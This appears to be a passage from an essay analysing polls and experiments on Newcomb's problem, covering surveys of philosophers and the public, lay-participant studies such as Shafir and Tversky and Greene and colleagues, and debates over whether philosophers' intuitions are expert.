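Philosophy undergraduates also took the 2009 survey. According to *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, 40 of 217 (18.4%) favoured one box and 35 (16.1%) favoured two. More than half (114) said they were not familiar enough with the problem. Among the 75 who took a side, 53% were one-boxers, compared with 40% of the faculty.

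These results are weak evidence that philosophers start out evenly divided and move towards two boxes as they learn more. The 13-point gap is barely statistically significant, since two groups of these sizes with the same underlying opinions would differ by that much about one time in thirty. Nobody followed the students to see whether they changed their minds. As the post acknowledges, faculty have been through further selection as well as further study, and one-boxers may have been more likely to leave philosophy.

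The differences between fields are mostly small. The 2020 post covers 26 fields besides decision theory, chiefly at the comparable departments, where 470 philosophers divided 28% to 43% in favour of two boxes. In the biggest fields the results are close to that:

| Field | People | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemology | 129 | 32% | 47% |
| Metaphysics | 123 | 32% | 44% |
| Normative ethics | 102 | 32% | 42% |
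| Philosophy of language | 100 | 25% | 47% |
| Philosophy of mind | 96 | 25% | 45% |

One-boxers were ahead in only two fields. Specialists in Greek and Roman philosophy favoured one box by 41% to 29% (7 people to 5), and aestheticians by 29% to 21% (4 to 3). If one-boxers and two-boxers are split 28 to 43, a random group of twelve would have a one-boxing majority about one time in seven, so a couple of exceptions among 26 fields are to be expected. The post's author guessed that such specialists have had less contact with the culture of analytic philosophy and so answer more like the general public, but called this a low-confidence guess made after seeing the numbers.

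A reader commenting on *2020 philpapers survey results* sorted the respondents by their other opinions instead, and listed 17 groups in which one-boxing was at least as common as two-boxing. Communitarians in political philosophy favoured one box by 84 to 67, and virtue ethicists, who put good character at the centre of ethics, by 112 to 100. These groups are larger than the aestheticians, but the survey had 100 questions with two or more answers each, and among hundreds of groups some will differ from the average by chance.

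The effect of religious belief is harder to assess. The title of the post about the 2009 results links theism with one-boxing, but decision theorists are also less religious than other faculty, so a difference between theists and atheists could partly be a difference in speciality. Philosophers of religion provide a weak check. In 2020, 78% of those with a view on God's existence were believers, compared with 17% of other philosophers, but the 15 at comparable departments who answered the Newcomb question split almost evenly, with five for one box and six for two. The comment's list also includes people who consider the moral argument the strongest one for God's existence. They favoured one box by 22 to 12, but atheists can hold that view too. These numbers are consistent with theists leaning modestly towards one box or not leaning at all.

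### Readers, voters and viewers

In polls of people outside philosophy, by contrast, more respondents choose one box than both. The oldest poll drew on readers of Gardner's columns in *Scientific American*. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, a paper mainly about newer experiments, reports that 652 readers wrote in with their opinions in 1974, and that 483 (74%) would take one box and the rest would take both. These readers had seen an argument for each choice before they wrote, so their answers partly reflected which argument had persuaded them.

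*The obvious problem that no one can agree on*, a video script by Yost and Mebius for the science channel Veritasium, reports two recent, much larger polls. In 2016 the *Guardian* polled more than 31,000 people, of whom 53.5% were one-boxers and 46.5% two-boxers. Veritasium then polled its own audience and received more than 24,000 responses, two-thirds of them from one-boxers. The finished video, which was online by March 2026, can't have swayed these voters because it includes their result, though some of them may have met the problem elsewhere.

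The split among LessWrong readers is even more lopsided. Decision theory researchers Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected all the polls of Newcomb's problem they could find, including two of the forum's annual reader surveys. In both surveys, a very large majority favoured one box. LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has argued for one-boxing there at length. His arguments may have convinced readers, or the forum may attract people who already agreed with him, and we can't tell which from the survey results alone.

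Across the polls that Oesterheld and Treutlein collected, philosophers, and especially decision theorists, favour two boxes, while most other groups favour one. The largest of these polls were the closest to an even split. This may be because the small polls came from close-knit communities whose members influence each other. The Veritasium poll does not fit this pattern, since it is one of the largest but far from even.

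The last column of the table leaves out everyone who did not choose a side:

| Poll | Who answered | One box | Two boxes | Neither | One-boxers among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American*, 1974 | 652 readers | 74% | 26% | none reported | 74% |
| PhilPapers, 2009 | 931 philosophers | 21.3% | 31.4% | 47.4% | 40% |
| PhilPapers, 2009 | 217 philosophy undergraduates | 18.4% | 16.1% | 65.4% | 53% |
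| *Guardian*, 2016 | over 31,000 people | 53.5% | 46.5% | none reported | 53.5% |
| PhilPapers, 2020 | 1,071 philosophers who knew the problem | 31.2% | 39.0% | 30.8% | 44% |
| PhilPapers, 2020 | 48 decision theorists, included in the row above | 21% | 73% | about 6% | 22% |
| Veritasium, reported 2026 | over 24,000 viewers | about 67% | about 33% | none reported | about 67% |

### Why the polls are hard to compare

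If the *Guardian* and Veritasium had drawn their voters at random from the same public, each result would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. The results are 13 points apart. Chance can't explain that, so either the audiences differ or the two polls presented the problem differently. A bigger poll of the same kind would only measure one audience's answers more precisely.

Everyone in these polls chose to take part, which could have skewed the results. If the people who saw the *Guardian* poll were evenly divided, one-boxers would need to be only 15% more likely to vote than two-boxers to produce the 53.5% result, which is easy to believe. To make up two-thirds of the responses from an evenly divided Veritasium audience, one-boxers would have to be twice as likely to respond. That seems unlikely, but people who watch a science channel are not a cross-section of the public.

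If philosophers in general were evenly split, two-boxers would only have to be 25% more likely than one-boxers to answer to produce their lead. Such a difference is less likely here than in a newspaper poll, because philosophers signed up to answer at least 50 questions, not for a puzzle about boxes. Bourget and Chalmers also knew something about the people who had not replied. When they reweighted the answers to match the gender and specialities of everyone they had invited, the one-boxers' share of those who chose a side rose only from 44% to 45%. They could not correct for traits they had not recorded, such as a taste for puzzles. Among decision theorists, two-boxers would have to be three and a half times as likely as one-boxers to answer to produce their lead from an even split, so their majority is probably real.

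A "don't know" option can matter just as much. In 2020, 330 of the 1,071 philosophers who knew the problem gave an answer other than one box or two. If they had been forced to choose and had split two to one for one-boxing, as Veritasium's viewers did, there would have been 549 one-boxers and 522 two-boxers, a narrow majority for one box. There is no particular reason to think they would have split this way, but the claim that philosophers favour two boxes depends on letting nearly a third of them abstain, while none of the reports of the public polls mentions anyone abstaining. Abstentions hardly affect the result for decision theorists, because almost all of them took a side.

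People may also have had different problems in mind. In Veritasium's video, a supercomputer has correctly predicted thousands of people "almost every time", and the presenters tell viewers not to worry about how it does so. The philosophers had no such description. One presenter, a firm two-boxer, says he would take one box if his choice could change the past, if he were playing repeatedly, or if he could commit himself before the prediction. Anyone who voted for one box while picturing one of those situations might agree with him about the standard problem. Someone in the video also remarks that the way to win is to be the kind of person who takes one box and then take both at the last second. A tally does not distinguish people who vote for two boxes because they hope to fool the machine from people who accept the argument for CDT.

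Polls record people's answers but not how they reached them. Decision theorists have usually spent years with the arguments, whereas one person in the Veritasium video chose the single box and, when asked why, could only say that the supercomputer was probably right. That response is closer to an intuition, in the sense that matters here, than most of what the surveys of philosophers collected. Decision theorists and viewers may have started with the same intuition, with only the decision theorists later arguing themselves out of it. The two groups may instead have had different intuitions from the start, or pictured different predictors. The polls would look much the same in each case. To find out which explanation is right, a researcher would have to describe the same case to everyone, check that they understood it, and ask for their reasons as well as their choice.

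## Experiments with people who have no training in decision theory

An experimenter can choose who answers, fix what they read and check that they understood it. Several have put Newcomb's problem to lay respondents, people with no training in philosophy or decision theory. Four samples published between 1979 and 2024 total only 250 people, less than a hundredth of the number who voted in the *Guardian* poll. One-boxers were the majority in three of the samples and a minority in the fourth, although the researchers had changed little about the experiment since the third.

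### Nineteen people, then forty

Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979. According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, 17 of their 19 participants would have taken one box. It was unclear whether the participants understood that their choice could not affect the prediction. Someone who thinks that taking one box today causes the predictor to have foreseen it yesterday has an ordinary causal reason to take one box. CDT and EDT then both recommend taking one box, so her answer is not evidence about which theory she finds attractive.

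The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to rule out that belief. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) they replaced the mysterious predictor with a computer program. Forty people answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas, in a session of about 40 minutes, and then read that they had one more chance to collect points. According to the instructions, which Neal reprints, a program "developed recently at MIT" had analysed their choices throughout the session and predicted the last one. Box A held 20 points. Box B held 250 if the program had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. Participants also read that 92% of those who took only Box B had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who took both. By these figures, the program was right about 92% of one-boxers and 83% of two-boxers. Participants told the person in charge their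 choice before pressing a key to see the result, so that nobody would suspect the program of changing its guess.

These figures do put the two theories in conflict:

- under EDT, taking Box B alone is worth 0.92 × 250 = 230 points
- under EDT, taking both is worth 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5 points
- under CDT, taking both is worth exactly 20 points more than taking Box B alone

Twenty-six people (65%) took Box B alone and 14 took both. But a random group of 40 from an evenly divided population would split at least this unevenly about one time in twelve.

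Shafir and Tversky saw no good reason to take one box when the choice can't influence the prediction. They attributed the result to *quasi-magical thinking*, in which people act as though they held a magical belief that they don't endorse. A football supporter may be doing this if she won't leave her seat during a penalty shoot-out, even though she doesn't believe that sitting there guides the ball.

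In the prisoner's dilemmas, some people had similarly defected when they learned the other player's choice, whether he had cooperated or defected, but cooperated when they didn't know it. Shafir and Tversky called such choices nonconsequential, because a person who worked through the possibilities one at a time would have defected. Many one-boxers likewise would take both boxes if they could see inside the opaque one, whether it was full or empty, but take only the opaque one when they can't.

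This pattern need not be a lapse in reasoning, though. Neal points out that supporters of both EDT and CDT generally take both boxes when both are transparent, since the choice then gives no further information about the contents. A person who takes one box only when she can't see inside it may be following EDT exactly. Calling her reasoning magical assumes that the causal theorist is right, which is what the two sides disagree about.

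Neal also objects that Shafir and Tversky did not pose a true Newcomb problem. He gives little weight to the unequal accuracies, and he allows that participants' belief in the program may be enough, even though it did not exist. He is more concerned that the prizes were small. Participants earned about $6 on average for the whole session, so the boxes were worth around a dollar, and people may have cared about something other than the money. They also spent little time on the question, and perhaps felt that the experimenters expected a quick answer. Nobody knows whether they thought the stated accuracy applied to them in particular once they had made up their minds.

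Neal also reports Arif Ahmed's doubt that participants may have thought the program worked by finding whatever caused their first inclination. If so, a participant who felt drawn to one box would already have had her evidence about Box B, whatever she then chose, and according to EDT she should have taken both boxes. Neal accepts the reasoning but sees little sign that participants thought of the program this way.

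The small stakes seem to be the most serious of these worries. Nozick noticed that even resolute two-boxers take one box when the visible prize is a dollar, and in this experiment it was worth a few cents. A participant could give that up to see whether the program had predicted her choice correctly. But the visible prize was about a twelfth of the hidden one, compared with a thousandth in the usual version, so one-boxers were giving up proportionately more.

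Shafir and Tversky found in their data afterward a simple rule that predicted people's final choice from their earlier answers with about 70% accuracy for both groups. Neal thinks this figure is too high because they tested the rule on the same 40 people they had used to find it. If some of the accuracy is real, people's choices about the boxes were related to their earlier answers and were not just whims.

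### A game show with two outcomes

Preston Greene, Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller and Michael Nielsen (2024) took up the problem again in the journal *Synthese*. They wanted bigger samples, a story that ruled out backward influence more firmly, and comprehension checks (questions that test whether a participant has understood the case). The manuscript of *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two experiments with United States residents recruited online.

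Greene and colleagues used a version of Newcomb's problem without boxes, which they borrowed from James Joyce, who had adapted it from Jordan Howard Sobel. Sobel thought that the boxes only added mechanical complications. In this version, a game show host offers you $1,000, which you may take or refuse. Before the show, a machine predicted what you would do. If it predicted that you would refuse, $1,000,000 went into your bank account, and if it predicted that you would take the money, nothing did. The machine has made two million predictions and has never been wrong. You can't look at your account until the show has started. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing, and taking it to two-boxing. The prizes were imaginary, and participants received a flat $1 in the first experiment and $1.50 in the second.

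In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused the thousand dollars. In the second, 61 of 92 took it. The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval for the share of one-boxers, which accounts only for sampling error. It is calculated by Wilson's method, which works well for small samples.

| Study | People counted | One box | Two boxes | Range for one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
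| MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | 19 | 17 (89%) | 2 (11%) | 69% to 97% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 26 (65%) | 14 (35%) | 50% to 78% |
| Greene and colleagues, experiment 1 | 99 | 84 (85%) | 15 (15%) | 76% to 91% |
| Greene and colleagues, experiment 2 | 92 | 31 (34%) | 61 (66%) | 25% to 44% |

One-boxing fell by 51 percentage points between the two experiments, much more than chance could explain. But Greene and colleagues had changed three things at once. They added a sentence saying that the machine collects information about you before you arrive and bases its prediction on that. They asked four comprehension questions instead of two. And they recruited people through Prolific instead of Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site where people do small tasks for pay.

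Any of these changes could have caused the fall, alone or together. The new sentence may have persuaded people that their choice had no influence on the money. The new questions may have changed how they thought about the machine. Or people on Prolific may be more willing to take the thousand dollars, in which case most of them would have taken both boxes in the original story too. All three changes applied to everyone in the second experiment, so no analysis of the answers can separate their effects. Researchers would need to vary the changes one at a time.

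Greene and colleagues think that the extra questions accounted for most of the difference in results. In the first experiment they had asked only what you would receive if the machine predicted correctly, which may have led people to compare $1,000,000 with $1,000 and forget the other outcomes. In the second they meant to ask about all four outcomes, including those in which the machine is wrong. (The manuscript prints one of the four questions twice, apparently by mistake.) Thinking about a wrong prediction may make it clear that the money is either in the account already or not. They reason that the new sentence can't have mattered as much, because Shafir and Tversky had also told people where the prediction came from and still found that a majority one-boxed.

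This is a fair guess, but it rests on a comparison with 40 people who were offered different prizes and faced a program that was often wrong. The comparison also gives no reason to discount the change of recruitment site as an explanation. Even if the questions were responsible, it may not be because they made the causal structure clearer.

Alternatively, the extra questions may have made the machine seem less reliable. After two million correct predictions, it must have seemed infallible to many people, and asking them what happens when it fails reminds them that it can. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational, though tempting, to think an infallible predictor calls for a different choice from a very reliable one, and attributes the temptation to a well-documented cognitive illusion. If participants were under that illusion, the extra questions could have dispelled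 it without making anyone think about causes. However, perceived reliability can't explain all the differences between studies, because most of Shafir and Tversky's participants took one box even though the program in that study made plenty of mistakes.

The questions also affected whose answers counted. Suppose a participant trusts the machine so much that she can't take seriously the idea that it could be wrong. If she is asked what she would have if she took the $1,000 after the machine had predicted a refusal, she might answer $1,000, because she thinks taking the money means there is no million. The correct answer is $1,001,000, so the researchers would drop her. She is also the sort of person who would refuse the money. Two more questions of this kind could therefore raise the share of two-boxers by excluding people like her, even if nobody changed their mind.

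### The recruits who were left out

Greene and colleagues excluded 244 of the 343 people they recruited for the first experiment and 228 of the 320 they recruited for the second, or 71% each time. They excluded people for not following the instructions, failing an attention check or getting any comprehension question wrong.

All participants also read an unrelated story about a pill and answered four comprehension questions about it. A single wrong answer to these questions excluded a participant from the results on Newcomb's problem, so some of the people excluded may have understood the game show. The manuscript does not break down the exclusions by reason, so the number who failed only the pill questions is unknown.

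The choices of the people who remained put only loose limits on what the whole group of recruits would have chosen. In the second experiment:

- if none of the 228 would have taken the $1,000, two-boxers were 61 of 320, or 19%
- if all of them would have, two-boxers were 289 of 320, or 90%

For the first experiment, the same calculation puts the share of two-boxers anywhere from 4% to 76%. Neither extreme is likely, but a moderate assumption is enough to reverse the second experiment's result. One-boxers would have been the majority of the 320 if fewer than 99 of the excluded people (about 43% of them) had been two-boxers. Only 15% of those who passed the checks in the first experiment were two-boxers.

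Greene and colleagues could reply that they never meant to describe all 320 people. There is good reason to have checks, because someone who clicks through a survey without reading it has no intuition about Newcomb's problem, and counting her answer would only add noise. If the excluded people had chosen at random, two-boxers would have made up about 55% of everyone in the second experiment and 40% in the first, so some of the difference between the experiments would remain even if everyone were counted.

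People who pass eight comprehension questions may differ from other people in more than attention. They are probably more patient with small print and more used to working through cases, and either trait might incline them towards the argument for two boxes. The 66% figure therefore applies to the kind of person who passed these checks, and extending it to lay people in general would take further evidence. Nor is it directly comparable with results from the older studies, whose participants faced no such checks.

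### What two-boxers hope to hear

The same experiments tested whether lay two-boxers think like causal theorists. Joyce separates an act's *auspiciousness*, or how welcome it would be to learn that you had done it, from its *efficacy*, or how much good it does. Two-boxing scores better on efficacy and one-boxing on auspiciousness. Joyce thinks this is why people feel torn, and that they should go by efficacy when deciding what to do. Richard Jeffrey, whose work is the classic statement of EDT, saw no practical difference between preferring an act as news and preferring it as a choice, since the person who acts "makes the news".

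To see which description fits ordinary people, Greene and colleagues asked participants to imagine waking up after a night of heavy drinking, unable to remember what they had decided on the show. They then asked which choice participants would prefer to learn they had made. A two-boxer who thinks like Joyce should hope to learn that she refused the thousand dollars, because then she is almost certainly a millionaire.

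| | Prefers to learn she took the $1,000 | Prefers to learn she refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, took it (15 people) | 9 | 6 |
| Experiment 1, refused it (84) | 8 | 76 |
| Experiment 2, took it (61) | 56 | 5 |
| Experiment 2, refused it (31) | 1 | 30 |

Hardly any of the two-boxers in the second experiment gave Joyce's answer. Greene and colleagues had predicted that most would, and they concluded that something other than his distinction leads lay people to take both boxes. At one point they also suggest that people lack the capacity to draw the distinction, but one question isn't enough to establish that. Someone who has just chosen to take the money may hear "What would you prefer to learn that you had done?" as asking whether she stands by her choice. The question doesn't mention the bank account. She could answer that she would rather have taken the $1,000 and still say, if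 asked a moment later, that she would love to find a million in her account.

The answers also raise a doubt about whether these 61 people believed that the machine's prediction was connected to their choice. Someone who thought the two were unrelated would take the $1,000 and also hope to learn that they had taken it, because they would be $1,000 richer. EDT would agree with them, since on that view the choice is no evidence about the million. The comprehension questions tested whether participants knew the payoffs, but not whether they believed in the machine's record or thought it applied to them.

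If many two-boxers in the second experiment privately dismissed the machine, they faced a case in which CDT and EDT agree, so they were not choosing one theory over the other. In the first experiment, 6 of the 15 two-boxers gave Joyce's answer, compared with 5 of 61 in the second. We would expect this if the second experiment mainly added people who did not take the prediction seriously, but 15 people are far too few to settle it. It would have been more informative to ask participants how likely they thought the million was if they took the $1,000 and if they refused it.

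Greene and colleagues used the story about the pill to test another explanation of two-boxing. Many people are *future-biased*, meaning that they prefer pain to be in the past and pleasure to be in the future. Two-boxers say that the million is already there or not and that there is no point in considering what is over and done with, which sounds like the same attitude. In the pill story, you have had treatment for a fatal genetic disease and must also take a pill, which causes pain in one version and pleasure in the other. You wake up unable to remember whether you have taken it, and say whether you would rather learn that you have or that you still need to.

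Future bias was about as common among two-boxers as among one-boxers (40% of two-boxers and 36% of one-boxers in the first experiment, 38% and 42% in the second). With samples of this size, a real difference of 15 points could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, there is no sign that two-boxers choose as they do because they care less about the past in general. A person can care a great deal about the past and still think it has no bearing on what to do next.

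### A small doubt about influence

Greene and colleagues deny that most people take one box once they understand the case. They are disputing an argument for EDT, which holds that taking one box reveals an intuition in favour of EDT, that most people take one box and so have this intuition, and that an intuition most people share is a reason to adopt a theory that agrees with it. They also use the second experiment against the causal theorist who thinks that most people choose wrongly. In their view, people usually take one box because they tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal connection, and if there were such a connection, CDT would recommend one box too.

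One experiment out of four is weak grounds for denying that most people are one-boxers, particularly when nobody knows why its result differed. But even if most people are one-boxers, the argument for EDT has a weakness, because a person can take one box without having an intuition in favour of EDT. FDT, for example, also recommends taking one box.

Dilip Ninan offered another explanation in "Illusions of Influence in Newcomb's Problem" (2014), which Greene and colleagues summarise. He starts with medical cases that have the same structure as Newcomb's problem, such as Susan's decision about smoking. If people who take one box were responding to the evidence their choice provides, they should also want Susan to abstain, but on the whole they don't. Ninan infers that something else makes one-boxing attractive. He suggests that anyone facing such an uncanny predictor should give at least a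 little credence to the idea that her choice affects what is in the box. With the usual prizes, even a little credence is enough to favour taking one box.

Suppose that the predictor is perfect, and let c be your credence that your choice settles what is in the opaque box. If it does, one-boxing gets you $1,000,000 and two-boxing gets you $1,000. If it doesn't, the million is there with some fixed probability p whatever you do. Under CDT:

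- one-boxing is worth c × 1,000,000 + (1 − c) × p × 1,000,000
- two-boxing is worth c × 1,000 + (1 − c) × (p × 1,000,000 + 1,000)

The value of one-boxing minus the value of two-boxing is c × 1,000,000 − 1,000. This difference does not depend on p, so one-boxing is better whenever c is greater than 0.001. A strict causal theorist who thinks there is one chance in 500 that she has misunderstood how the predictor works should therefore take one box.

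This explains why choices change with the prizes. If the visible sum is $1, a credence of one in a million that your choice has an effect is enough to make one-boxing right, and if it is $900,000, you need a credence of 90%. Resolute two-boxers who switch when the visible sum is $1, and one-boxers who switch when it is $900,000, could all be following CDT with different small doubts. Whatever the predictor's accuracy, the threshold for c is the same as the threshold for the weight Nozick's compromise gives to evidential value. So someone who thinks her choice probably has no effect, but isn't certain, will choose the same way at every size of prize as someone who is certain of it but gives some weight to evidential value. Their choices don't distinguish them, so one has to ask them what they think their choice can affect.

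Ninan's explanation works less well for Shafir and Tversky's participants, because their prizes were much closer together. If the choice did settle what was in Box B, with the stated accuracies, taking Box B alone would have been better by 230 − 62.5 = 167.5 points. If it didn't, taking both would have been better by 20. If c is a participant's credence that the choice settled the contents, CDT favors taking Box B alone only if c × 167.5 is greater than (1 − c) × 20, which requires a credence of about 11%. Perhaps some participants thought there was a one-in-nine chance that their choice would affect points a computer had already assigned, but it is harder to believe that 26 out of 40 did. They may have held such a belief without putting a number on it, which brings Ninan's explanation close to the quasi-magical thinking that Shafir and Tversky described.

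The second game-show experiment raises the opposite problem. If people weigh their doubts as Ninan's argument requires, the 61 who took the money must have thought there was less than a one in a thousand chance that their choice had any influence. One extra sentence and two more questions can hardly have made most people that sure. More likely, the two-boxers thought their choice made no difference and didn't ask themselves how sure they were. Ninan's argument may therefore justify one-boxing better than it describes how people come to choose it.

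Neal's strict definition of the problem requires participants to believe the description firmly enough to ignore the possibility that they are mistaken about it. Someone who one-boxes because she is unsure whether her choice influences the prediction doesn't meet that condition, so her choice can't count as evidence for EDT. An experimenter can tell participants that the machine has finished its work, but can't make them certain of it. Greene and colleagues accept that even with their improved story, a determined reader can imagine that the machine gathers facts from the future.

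The contrast with Susan also doesn't prove that people are confused about causes, since FDT likewise recommends taking one box and lets Susan smoke. Ninan's account predicts that one-boxers will admit to some suspicion that their choice affects what is in the box, whereas someone attracted by FDT need not suspect this. None of the studies included a question about this suspicion.

### Acting for the sake of good news

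The psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky studied whether people try to produce signs of a good outcome when no predictor is involved ("Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies", 1984). Students held an arm in painfully cold water for as long as they could, exercised, and then repeated the cold-water test. Before the second test, the experimenters told them that there are two types of heart, one of which goes with a longer life, and that exercise changes people's tolerance of cold differently depending on the type. Some students were told that people with the healthier type last longer after exercise, and others that they give up sooner.

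The students tended to change how long they kept an arm in cold water in whichever direction was the good sign. Keeping an arm in cold water doesn't affect the type of heart a person has, so this looks like what causal theorists call managing the news. But most of the students denied trying to do this, and those who denied it were more likely than those who admitted it to conclude that their hearts were healthy.

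The students' denial limits what the experiment can show about EDT. If you know that you are holding on only because it would be a good sign, it is no longer much of a sign, and a careful follower of EDT would see no point in it. The students could enjoy the good news only while they did not notice where it came from, so they were probably deceiving themselves a little. That is different from finding it reasonable, on reflection, to choose an act for what it indicates. One-boxers, by contrast, say openly what they are doing and often explain why.

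Quattrone and Tversky came closer to testing an open choice when they asked students about an imaginary election. The students were more willing to vote if they believed that the result depended on turnout among people who shared their politics than if they believed it depended on voters who belonged to neither side. A single vote had the same effect in both cases, but in the first, students could take their own decision to vote as a sign that like-minded people would vote too. This is more like cooperating with a copy than like Susan's smoking, because the other voters are deciding the same question for similar reasons.

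People can also set aside a correlation when they know what causes it. In "Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions", York Hagmayer and Steven Sloman (2009) told participants that men who help with the housework tend to be healthier, and asked whether a friend who was worried about his health should start helping. Participants were much more likely to say yes if they had read that housework is good exercise than if they had read that a third factor makes some men both helpful and healthy. In the second case, helping would not change the friend's health, and most participants did not recommend it.

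That agrees with the popular verdict on Susan, and it suggests that lay people can tell a cause from a sign without training in decision theory. It is weaker evidence that they prefer CDT to EDT. A man who takes up housework because he is worried about his health has a different motive from the men in the statistics, so his doing it may not be a sign of anything, and EDT would then give the same advice as CDT. The participants were also given an explanation of the correlation, which Newcomb's problem doesn't include. Someone told only that a machine has been right two million times has to imagine how it makes its predictions, and whether she takes the thousand dollars may depend on what she imagines.

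## Whether decision theorists' judgements are better than other people's

Lay people's answers to Newcomb's problem seem to depend partly on how they imagine the predictor, and some lay people misread the case. A decision theorist is much less likely to misread it. She knows that the contents of the boxes are already fixed, she can derive what each theory recommends, and she has thought about many similar cases. It is natural to give her judgement more weight than a lay person's. Philosophers call this reasoning the expertise defence, which holds that the flaws experimenters find in lay intuitions do not discredit philosophers' trained intuitions.

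### The defence and its critics

Philosophers began to need such a defence in the early 2000s, when experimental philosophers started testing famous thought experiments on members of the public. They reported that people's verdicts varied with factors irrelevant to the truth, such as the order in which they read the cases. According to Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, nearly all the participants until the early 2010s were lay people. The defence has some appeal because we don't judge mathematics by the mistakes of people untrained in it. Its supporters add that trained philosophers are more likely to attend to the details of a case and keep track of which ones matter.

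Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, replied that the defence depends on the empirical claim that philosophical training protects people from the mistakes lay participants make. They surveyed the psychology of expertise, found that people are generally poor at predicting who will develop it, and saw no good reason to accept the claim about philosophers. Timothy Williamson (2011) answered that they had misunderstood the state of the argument, because they had produced no evidence that philosophical training works less well for thought experiments than for other tasks.

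Nado points out in *Philosophical expertise* that much of the debate since then has been about who bears the burden of proof. That matters less to someone who only wants to know how much to trust a decision theorist's judgement about Newcomb's problem. If nobody has evidence about how training affects such judgements, they have little reason to give the decision theorist's much more weight than anyone else's, and no reason to give it less.

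Alvin Goldman and Joel Pust held that intuitions are evidence, but that ordinary people's intuitions are better evidence because theory contaminates those of people who have studied the subject. This could happen in decision theory. A causal theorist who reads a new case may work out what causal decision theory recommends before she has any other reaction, and after twenty years she may do this so quickly that the result just seems true to her.

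One reply is that theory contaminates everyone's intuitions. Lay people have their own ideas about luck, fate and what machines can do, so we can't prefer their intuitions for being uncontaminated, and we may do better to rely on people whose theories are good. A radiologist's training, for example, lets her see a tumour where her patient sees a grey smudge. But what radiologists are taught has been tested, because other doctors have operated on many such patients and found out whether the tumour was there. The theories a decision theorist learns have had no comparable test, and they include the ones her intuitions are meant to help us choose between. If CDT has shaped her intuition about Newcomb's problem, that intuition adds little support to CDT. The same goes for one-boxers who learned decision theory from supporters of EDT or FDT.

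Which group to ask also depends on what one wants to find out. Ordinary people are the obvious authority on the ordinary idea of a sensible choice. But that idea could be mistaken, so someone who wants to know what is rational can't assume the public is right.

### How philosophers did when researchers tested them

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have run the best-known tests of whether philosophical training makes people's judgements less sensitive to the order in which they read cases. In 2012 they gave philosophers and other academics pairs of moral cases, and half the participants read each pair in the opposite order. The order affected the philosophers' judgements at least as much as everyone else's.

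Three years later, in *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to create the conditions in which expertise was most likely to help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, and used cases that most philosophers would recognise. They told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

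Some of the cases were versions of the runaway tram. Participants rated how good or bad it is to save the five by switching a boxcar to the other track, and by pushing a hiker in front of the boxcar or, in another version, dropping someone in front of it through a trapdoor. When switching came first, 24% of participants rated switching and pushing equally, compared with 45% when pushing came first, mainly because people who had just considered pushing judged switching more harshly. The order affected professors who specialised in ethics no less than other philosophers. Counting the pushing and trapdoor versions together, 26% of the ethics specialists gave equal ratings in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers.

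The other cases were closer to decision theory, because they asked people to choose between a certainty and a gamble. In one, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Program A will save 200. Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same two programs in terms of how many people would die. Schwitzgebel and Cushman combined the results with those of a similar case about a nuclear accident. The table gives the proportion who chose the gamble in the first such case they read:

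| | "Will die" wording | "Will be saved" wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics outside philosophy | 83% | 43% | 40 points |
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Philosophers who claimed expertise on this effect and a settled opinion about it (47 people) | 86% | 42% | 44 points |

Since the wordings were assigned at random, the result implies that nearly half of the philosophers would have chosen differently if they had read the other wording. Waiting and reflecting did not reduce the effect.

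The philosophers may have been responding sensibly to the wording. David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 will die" as "at least 600", which would make it reasonable to prefer Program A under the first wording and the gamble under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the effect should then have been just as strong in the second case each person read, which used the same kinds of wording. But it nearly disappeared there, with 60% choosing the gamble under one wording and 56% under the other.

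The result is also harder to extend to Newcomb's problem because the wording may only have broken a tie. Both programs save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either. The standard Newcomb problem has no tie under either EDT or CDT, so a convinced two-boxer might stick to her answer however an experimenter worded the case.

The results for principles were mixed. The doctrine of double effect implies that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who had judged switching before pushing accepted this principle, compared with 46% of those who had judged the cases in the other order. The 2015 study did not reproduce that difference, but 32% of the philosophers who had judged the trapdoor case called face-to-face harm morally better than impersonal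 harm, compared with 22% of those who had judged the pushing case. If philosophers adjust their principles to fit whichever cases they have just read, then an arbitrary choice of cases, or of their order, can affect their verdicts and, through reflective equilibrium, their theories.

Rini (2015), in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, objects to using familiar cases. A philosopher who already knows the tram problem and a chemist who has never heard of it are not doing the same task, so we can't learn whether philosophers have expertise by comparing them. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison between the two groups, but it doesn't account for the 47-point difference among the philosophers, who had read different wordings of the same choice. Rini's problem would be especially serious in any test of decision theorists, since they all know Newcomb's problem and most have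 a published or settled opinion about it.

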